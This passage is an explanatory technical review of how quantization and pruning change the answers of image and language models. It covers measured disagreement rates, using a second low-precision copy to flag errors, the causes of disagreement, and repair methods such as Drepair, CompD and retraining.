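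One remedy is to give both models the same preceding text at every step and compare only the next token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, did this for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. For each step, the study calculated the total variation between the original's token probabilities p and the altered copy's probabilities q:

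TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|.

The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.02 means that roughly 2% of the top tokens change. The relation held about equally well for quantization, pruning and random noise in the weights. It doesn't show how many final answers change, and the study doesn't cover that question.

Comparing final answers avoids counting harmless differences in wording. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted the questions on which quantization turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. This count leaves out cases where the two models give different wrong answers. The table shows the paper's results for 8-bit weights and activations on unaltered questions.

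| Model | Task | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, 8 bits | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Trivia | 82.19% | 81.95% | 2.07% |
| Llama 2 70B | Maths word problems | 54.59% | 54.28% | 14.25% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Trivia | 75.38% | 75.28% | 2.10% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Maths word problems | 43.29% | 42.60% | 12.51% |
| Cohere Command R+ | Maths word problems | 69.52% | 69.52% | 12.43% |

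For Command R+, the gains and losses cancelled exactly. At 4 bits, the chat version of Llama 2 did slightly better on the maths problems than its original (44.20%), although 18.35% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Quantization may have changed more of the maths answers because they are longer, or because the problems are harder and more choices were close to a tie. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that answer length predicted changed answers about as well as margin did in tasks with written answers. That analysis was exploratory, and the study varied features of the software that runs a model, not the precision of its weights.

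Some answers change because a model was restarted, not because the two versions differ. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting the 4-bit version of the model Clef-flash changed up to 20 decisions, while about 139 differed between the 4-bit version and the reference. Restarting changed 5 decisions at 8 bits and none at 16. A study of text changes would need to run each version repeatedly, or it could mistake this instability for an effect of the new wording.

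### Does disagreement show that an answer is wrong?

People who run a small language model on their own computer often have copies of it at more than one precision. *One Model, Two Precisions*, by two researchers at Intel, tests whether disagreement between two copies can indicate that an answer is wrong.

The idea builds on several studies of changed answers. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that quantization reduced confidence most on questions where the original model's confidence was already low. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the correct answers of an original model overlapped with those of its quantized versions, which ranged from 8 to 2 bits, and found changes in behaviour even where accuracy held steady. These studies used changed answers to judge a quantized model as a whole,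 while the Intel researchers used them to judge individual answers.

The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) on 8,398 multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and everyday situations. An 8-bit copy of the model answered each question, and a copy with 3 to 6 bits processed the same prompt. The researchers reduced the precision of only the main layers' weights, and they simulated the rounding. They compared single option letters, so no error could spread through a written answer.

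The 8-bit copy of the smaller model gave a different answer from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of questions. The 6-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8%, yet its accuracy was slightly higher (49.8% against 49.5%). For the larger model, the 6-bit and 8-bit copies disagreed on 9.8% of questions, and their accuracy was also almost equal.

The paper's figures imply that the smaller model's 8-bit copy was wrong about 67% of the time when its 6-bit copy disagreed with it, compared with 47% when they agreed. For the larger model, the rates were about 65% and 29%. But checking for disagreement would miss most errors, because the copies disagreed on only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

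A graded score worked better. It is 1 minus the probability that the lower-precision copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer. The researchers compared it with measures that need only the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, and with a second run of the 8-bit copy after moving every option one place. In the table, the AUC measures how well each score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The table also shows how much extra weight data the computer reads for each score, where 1 is a full run of the 8-bit copy.

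| Risk score | Extra cost | AUC, 0.6B | AUC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 0 | 0.680 | 0.766 |
| Small margin | 0 | 0.671 | 0.763 |
| 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence measures plus 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Shifted options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Confidence measures plus shifted options | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.815 |

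The 6-bit copy was no better than entropy, which takes no extra computation. Combining it with the three confidence measures added 0.009 over entropy for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one, which could be chance. The copy's score largely overlapped with entropy (rank correlation 0.83). The score from shifting the options overlapped less (0.47), so it added more. Small margins were the weakest of the three confidence measures here, although they had been the best predictor of disagreement in image networks. A model can choose the right answer by a small margin or a wrong one by a large margin.

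Using fewer bits made the signal worse. At 3 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 24.6%, about the level of guessing, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two copies had an AUC of 0.410. The quantized copy answered almost at random, so it differed most from the full-precision copy when that copy was confident. Confident answers are more often right, so a larger divergence made a correct answer slightly more likely.

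The signal doesn't seem to depend on quantization either. Copies of the smaller model with random weight noise as large as the 4-bit rounding errors had an average AUC of 0.597 (range 0.531 to 0.649 over three draws), compared with 0.550 for the 4-bit copy.

If the larger model is also available, using entropy alone to choose which questions to send to it works better than either kind of second run. Sending the 20% of questions with the highest shifted-option scores to the larger model raised accuracy from 49.5% to 56.7%. With the same total compute, selecting by entropy alone made it possible to send 51% of the questions, which raised accuracy to 61.3%. Without a larger model, averaging the probabilities from the original and shifted option orders raised accuracy to 52.3%.

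These results cover two small models from one family, quantized by simple rounding and tested on multiple-choice questions. Better quantization methods or larger models could give different results. The experiments also did not include a lower-precision copy with shifted options, so they don't show whether reordering the options makes models at two precisions disagree more often.

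## What disagreements reveal about a model, and how far they can be repaired

Two mutations can cause the same number of disagreements for different reasons, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for the other. The experiments on margins, clipping and accuracy loss point to three likely causes, and a developer can test for each.

### Three causes and their tests

If most disagreements occur at small margins, the original barely separates the classes involved, and quantization mostly changes answers that were already close. Sorting the inputs by the original's margin will show whether this is the case, and listing the two labels in each disagreement will show which classes the model confuses. A finer rounding grid would reduce the number of disagreements, but the original would still be unsure of these inputs. It probably needs more training examples of the confused classes.

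Disagreements at large margins probably come from clipping or a faulty conversion, since ordinary 8-bit rounding rarely reverses the order of two scores that far apart. A developer can first run the converted model without quantization. If it also disagrees with the original, the conversion is at fault. Otherwise, the developer can calibrate again with images that include the mutation, or return parts of the network to floating point, as Rane did with types of operation. A build calibrated on fresh, ordinary images should serve as a control, because Rane found that fresh images alone can repair many disagreements.

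A mutation may also make both models much less accurate. If the excess accuracy loss is close to zero, quantization is not the problem, and the original's training data probably included too few such images. But heavy blur can destroy the detail that distinguishes two classes, and then more training won't help. Asking people to label the mutated images would show whether enough detail is left.

### An invented case with brightened photographs

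Suppose a phone app recognizes groceries, and its developers test the original and 8-bit versions of its model on 10,000 photographs. The two versions disagree on 60 of them. When the developers brighten the same photographs and test again, the versions disagree on 600.

| Original's margin | Clear images | Disagreements | Brightened images | Disagreements | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
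| Below 1 | 400 | 56 | 1,400 | 210 | 205 |
| 1 or more | 9,600 | 4 | 8,600 | 390 | 35 |
| Total | 10,000 | 60 | 10,000 | 600 | 240 |

Brightening gives more images small margins, but hardly changes the disagreement rate among small-margin images (14% on clear images and 15% on brightened ones). If the models disagreed on brightened images at the same rates as on clear images with similar margins, there would be about 200 disagreements, so smaller margins account for about 140 of the additional 540. Most of the 210 small-margin disagreements are between whole and skimmed milk, whose cartons look alike.

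The developers then recalibrate with brightened photographs in the sample. Confident disagreements fall from 390 to 35, while low-margin ones barely change. A control build calibrated on new ordinary photographs still has 570 disagreements in total. Clipping therefore caused most of the confident disagreements.

Brightening the photographs lowers the original's accuracy by 15.0 points, from 95.0% to 80.0%, and the first 8-bit version's by 18.3 points, from 94.8% to 76.5%. Most of the 8-bit version's loss is therefore shared with the original, and the excess accuracy loss is 3.3 points. Recalibration raises the 8-bit version's accuracy on brightened photographs to 79.4% and leaves its accuracy on clear ones unchanged, which cuts the excess to 0.4 points.

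The results differ because the tests measure different things. Clipping explains most of the disagreements, but a gap in the original model's training explains most of the lost accuracy. Recalibrating alone would remove 60% of the disagreements, but the app would still get one in five bright photographs wrong.

### Which images and classes a compressed model loses

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks for each of several kinds of compression and 30 without compression, so that their results would depend less on chance differences between training runs. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they tested whether compression changed accuracy on that class by more or less than it changed overall accuracy. They also listed the images on which the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that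 of the 30 uncompressed ones.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | | |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed range | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

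With a fixed range, 8-bit quantization lowered overall accuracy by only 0.22 points, but the researchers found that it affected 119 of 1,000 classes unequally. This count overstates the effect, because their 5% significance threshold should flag about 50 classes by chance, and it flagged 58 even at 16 bits.

The image counts have a similar problem, because most of the changed answers at 16 and 8 bits probably come from training rather than rounding. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each kind of compression. Their 16-bit networks changed the usual answer on about 4% of the images, nearly as many as their 8-bit networks did, whereas 16-bit conversion changed at most 0.33% of answers in Rane's TensorRT tests. The image count clearly stands out only for heavy pruning.

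The team then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, without telling them which ones compression had affected.

| Feature of the image | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Requires a fine distinction between classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Blur, low contrast, superimposed text or similar | 13.72% | 14.37% |
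| Cartoon, painting or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |

The clearest difference between the two groups is that affected images more often require fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. This fits the small-margin explanation, as does the uncompressed networks' lower accuracy on affected images (39.81%, compared with 76.75% on the whole test set). Blur and other corruptions were no more common among the affected images, but the test set contained ordinary photographs, so this result has little bearing on severe fog or noise.

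The mammograms that Kotla and Gomez tested show a different pattern. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three training runs, on the images where the two models' probabilities differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.8).

| Network | Images, all runs | Original's accuracy on them | 8-bit accuracy on them | Original's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 123 | 70.1% | 30.7% | 73.0% |
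| VGG-16 | 56 | 76.8% | 22.3% | 72.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 211 | 52.4% | 44.6% | 69.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 114 | 74.5% | 25.5% | 71.7% |

The only labels are malignant and benign, so when the two models disagree, exactly one is right. For three of the networks, the original was about as accurate on the images they disagreed on as on the whole test set. These images were evidently no harder than usual, so quantization must have caused unusually large errors on them. Wide ResNet-50 looks more like the ImageNet case, since its original also did much worse than usual on these images. The samples are small, and VGG-16 had only four such images in one training run.

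Average accuracy also didn't show how one network's recognition of each class had changed. After quantization, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, but its F1 score fell from 61.3 to 23.7. F1 combines the share of malignant cases a model detects with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct. The 8-bit version apparently missed most malignant cases in at least one of the three runs.

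Low similarity between the two models was a better warning of an 8-bit error than low confidence. For ResNet-50, the quarter of predictions with the lowest similarity was 30.3 points less accurate than the rest, compared with 17.4 points for the quarter with the lowest confidence. The other networks had gaps of 20.6 to 31.0 points for similarity and 15.4 to 18.8 for confidence. But computing the similarity requires running the original, and anyone who can do that for every image could use its more accurate answer instead. The measure is more useful as a check before release, as the paper proposes.

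*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also found that quantizing language models changed their answers to some questions as much as half the time, and to others hardly ever. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B shifted responses by −10.3% for people described as short and by +7% for men.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the milder conclusion that quantization did not usually widen differences between groups. On WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes, the gap in accuracy between male and female cases generally changed by less than 3%. The two studies used different tests and models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

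### Different explanations behind the same label

Two models can agree on a label for different reasons. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) looked for such cases in five image classifiers. They quantized only the weights, to 8 and 4 bits, and tested the networks on photographs of pizza and steak and of motorbikes and bicycles.

They used two methods to map the parts of a photograph that influenced an answer. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the regions that raise a class's score. LIME repeatedly hides or changes parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting answers. The table gives the average correlation between the original model's map and the quantized model's, where 1 means the two maps have the same pattern.

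| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The maps for EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 changed most. Rane also found by far the most disagreements in EfficientNet-B0 and a later MobileNet, so large changes in the maps may be an early sign of the same damage. But LIME changes the image at random, so two runs on the same model can produce different maps. Comparing maps from repeated LIME runs on the full-precision model would show how much of the low correlation comes from LIME itself.

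The quantized models' maps still marked regions that mattered to the predictions. Rabbi and colleagues removed the most important regions first and measured how the model's confidence fell, then revealed them first on a blurred image and measured how it rose. The gap between the two results is larger for a better map. Under Grad-CAM, it barely changed for DenseNet161 (0.368 for the original and 0.364 at 4 bits) and rose from 0.243 to 0.291 for EfficientNet-B0. The quantized EfficientNet apparently relied on different regions, which Grad-CAM could still identify.

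On images that only the original classified correctly, the Grad-CAM maps differed much more. Their average correlations at 8 bits ranged from −0.626 to −0.051. The overlap score between the most important fifths of the two maps was generally below 0.12, and two randomly chosen fifths would score about 0.11. The paper concludes that quantization errors usually come with a shift to different visual evidence. But Grad-CAM maps one class at a time. If each map explained its own model's answer, one might show the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak, and the maps could differ even if both models used the image in almost the same way. Mapping the same class for both models would show whether they used different evidence.

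Language models can explain their answers in words, for example by listing the input words that mattered most. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found that quantization made such lists less faithful on average, particularly in smaller models, and that no quantization method was consistently better than the others.

If quantization changes the map of which image regions a model relies on but not the label, the quantized model and the original may still disagree when the input is mutated. For example, if the original recognizes a bicycle by its frame and the quantized model by its wheels, fog over the wheels could make them disagree. An experiment could test this by covering the regions where the two maps differ and counting disagreements.

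### Training a model to withstand quantization

Hu and colleagues compared standard training with quantization-aware training, adversarial training (which adds attacked inputs to the training data), and Mixup (which trains on blends of two inputs and their labels). They tested each quantized network against its full-precision original on ordinary and shifted test sets. The table gives the average size of the accuracy change at 8 bits, in percentage points.

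| Network and converter | Standard | Quantization-aware | Adversarial | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, TensorFlow Lite | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| LeNet-5, Core ML | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-20, TensorFlow Lite | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| ResNet-20, Core ML | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50 (wildlife), TensorFlow Lite | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 (wildlife), Core ML | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

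Counting the 16-bit versions too, quantization-aware training did at least as well as standard training in 10 of 12 comparisons. It did worse for ResNet-20 under 8-bit TensorFlow Lite and for the wildlife ResNet-50 under 16-bit Core ML. Adversarial training did at least as well as standard training in 11 of 15 comparisons, and Mixup did in 8 of 15. Those 15 include the film-review network, which could not use quantization-aware training.

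The paper shows the corresponding disagreements only in charts. According to its text, quantization-aware training reduced disagreements on the shifted sets for TensorFlow Lite models, while Mixup increased them on corrupted images. All three alternatives reduced disagreements on natural changes, such as pictures from other camera traps. Quantization-aware training therefore performed best overall, though each result comes from a single trained network.

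This experiment tested mutations absent from training, since no strategy trained on fog, glass blur or the other corruptions in the test sets. However, none of the strategies reliably closed gaps in the original's training. Quantization-aware training improved accuracy before quantization on 12 of 17 digit test sets but only 5 of 20 photograph sets. Mixup improved it on 6 of the digit sets and 12 of the photograph sets.

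### Retraining on the disagreements

A more direct repair is to train on the inputs that caused disagreements. Hu and colleagues collected the ordinary test inputs on which the original disagreed with at least one quantized version and added them to the training data. They trained the original for 5 or 10 more passes over this data, then quantized it again.

| Network | Disagreements before | After | Old ones remaining | New ones |
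|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| LeNet-5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| NiN | 540 | 401 | 47 | 354 |
| ResNet-20 | 536 | 480 | 100 | 380 |
| LSTM | 13 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GRU | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3,834 | 3,324 | 2,230 | 1,094 |
| ResNet-50 | 469 | 462 | 24 | 438 |

Retraining removed 445 of ResNet-50's 469 disagreements and created 438 others. The first figure overstates the improvement, because the test pictures that caused the original disagreements had been added to the training data. Among the 7,685 pictures that were not added, 5.7% caused a disagreement after retraining, almost the same as the 5.8% of all pictures before it. The network seems to have memorized the added pictures and changed slightly in other ways, while remaining about as likely to disagree on the rest.

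The total number of disagreements fell for seven of the eight networks, by 26% for NiN, so the paper's conclusion that retraining fails to reduce it is slightly too strong. But the experiment lacks a control network trained for equally long without the added inputs. The results for DenseNet-121 suggest that this control would matter, because its disagreements fell from 2,035 to 7 under 8-bit Core ML but rose from 2,830 to 3,319 under 8-bit TensorFlow Lite. Extra training may have fixed whatever made the Core ML conversion go wrong, regardless of which pictures the researchers added.

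The researchers retrained on unaltered inputs and reported results only for unaltered inputs, so the experiment gives no evidence about disagreements under fog, noise or any other mutation.

### Correcting the quantized model's output

A model inside a packaged phone app is hard to retrain, so Tian and colleagues left the quantized model alone and added a small neural network, Drepair, after it. Drepair takes the quantized model's list of probabilities and predicts the label that the original would have given. Because it doesn't receive the image, it always gives the same correction to two images with the same probabilities. It can therefore learn only regular patterns, for example that the original usually outputs 4 when the quantized model rates 9 as slightly more likely.

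For each pair of models, the team trained Drepair on 400 seed images and 400 altered images that their search program, DFLARE, had found to make the models disagree. They then tested it on 100 other images of each kind. They did this five times, so that every image was used in a test. The headline figure, a 48.48% reduction in disagreements, comes from a pruned LeNet-4. For the 12 quantized models, the reduction ranged from 14.5% to 38.7%, averaging about 26%.

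The models disagreed on half of the test images, far more than in ordinary use. When disagreements are rarer, it matters more how often Drepair introduces one where the models already agreed. The last column of the next table gives the disagreement rate at which Drepair would create as many disagreements as it removes.

| Quantized model | Disagreements repaired | Agreements spoiled | Break-even rate |
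|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 35.68% | 0.00% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 (TensorFlow Lite) | 30.56% | 0.36% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-20 (TensorFlow Lite) | 15.04% | 0.52% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 36.28% | 6.44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.94% | 4.01% | 17% |
| VGG-16 | 25.64% | 6.88% | 21% |

Suppose the ResNet-20 in the fourth row disagrees with its original on 100 of 10,000 ordinary photographs. Drepair would repair about 36 of these disagreements and create about 638 new ones, raising the total to roughly 700. Using Drepair only when the quantized model's margin is small might avoid many of the new ones.

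Repair also made new disagreements only slightly harder to find. DFLARE still succeeded from every seed on the six repaired models the team retested, though it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many queries as before on the three quantized ImageNet models among them. The images used to train and test Drepair all came from DFLARE's six noise and blur operators, so it is unclear whether the correction would work on images changed by brightness or displacement. An attempt to adapt Drepair to speech recognition, where the output is a whole sentence, failed.

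### Fine-tuning on inputs that a search finds

*Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes CompD, a program that searches for disagreements and then changes the compressed model's weights. It starts from 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and alters each one ten times. At each step, it uses gradients from a floating-point simulation of the 8-bit model to raise the original's confidence in its answer while lowering the compressed model's confidence in the same answer.

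To repair the quantized model, CompD labels the altered images with the original model's predictions and mixes them with the ordinary training data, leaving out images whose alteration changed the original's prediction. It then fine-tunes the simulated model at a hundredth of the normal learning rate and converts it to 8-bit integers again. The researchers held out another set of altered images to test whether the benefit carried over. The table counts images for which the alteration changed the quantized model's prediction but not the original's.

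| Quantized model | Repair images, before | After | Held-out images, before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 767 | 0 | 389 | 236 | 92.78% | 92.86% |
| ResNet18 | 554 | 0 | 310 | 219 | 95.76% | 95.64% |
| DenseNet121 | 2,751 | 167 | 1,450 | 330 | 95.16% | 94.74% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the disagreements on the images used for repair. On held-out images, it reduced them by 39% for VGG11, 29% for ResNet18 and 77% for DenseNet121. DenseNet121 had also lost the most accuracy in quantization, because the conversion could not merge its layers in the usual way. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped most where there was a specific fault to correct.

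Even the held-out images are ones that caused disagreements before the repair. When the researchers searched again on the repaired models, they found about as many disagreements as before. The repair evidently changed which inputs the two models disagree on without making such inputs much rarer.

The repaired models resisted ordinary adversarial attacks better. When FGSM could change each pixel by up to 8/255, repair raised the 8-bit ResNet18's accuracy from 40.18% to 54.44%, above the original's 41.24%. But FGSM is also a gradient-based attack, so this result is only weak evidence about how the repaired models handle fog or blur.

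Neither CompD nor Drepair has a published test on a mutation category missing from its repair data. A developer could easily run one by repairing a model with noisy and blurred images, then comparing the number of disagreements before and after the repair on foggy, brightened and shifted versions of new photographs. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model for just as long on ordinary images would show how much of any improvement came from extra training alone.

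### When the original is wrong

Drepair and CompD both treat the original's answer as the target. That makes sense for a developer who has tested the original thoroughly and wants those results to hold for the quantized model. Whether it raises accuracy depends on the cause of the disagreements.

Repairing disagreements at small margins would improve accuracy little. In Rane's ONNX Runtime build of ResNet-50, a perfect repair would add only 12 correct answers on 7,854 photographs. The gain can be much larger for confident disagreements. On the mammograms where the two versions of ResNet-50 differed most, copying the original's answers would raise the quantized version's accuracy from about 31% to 70%. For Wide ResNet-50, the gain would be only about 8 points.

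The original model may also be wrong about a mutated image, even if it was right about the seed. DFLARE accepts any disagreement, including one where only the quantized model is still correct. Drepair would then learn to replace that correct answer with the original's mistake. CompD reduces this risk by leaving out images where the mutation changed the original's answer.

When the seed image has a known label, that label is a better target for repair. A mild mutation leaves the label unchanged, so a repair could train on the correct answer without extra labelling. The quantized model would then disagree with the original wherever it had learned to correct the original's mistakes, so a higher disagreement count could indicate success. Training the original on the same mutated images and quantizing it again would avoid this problem and also address the gap in the original's training.
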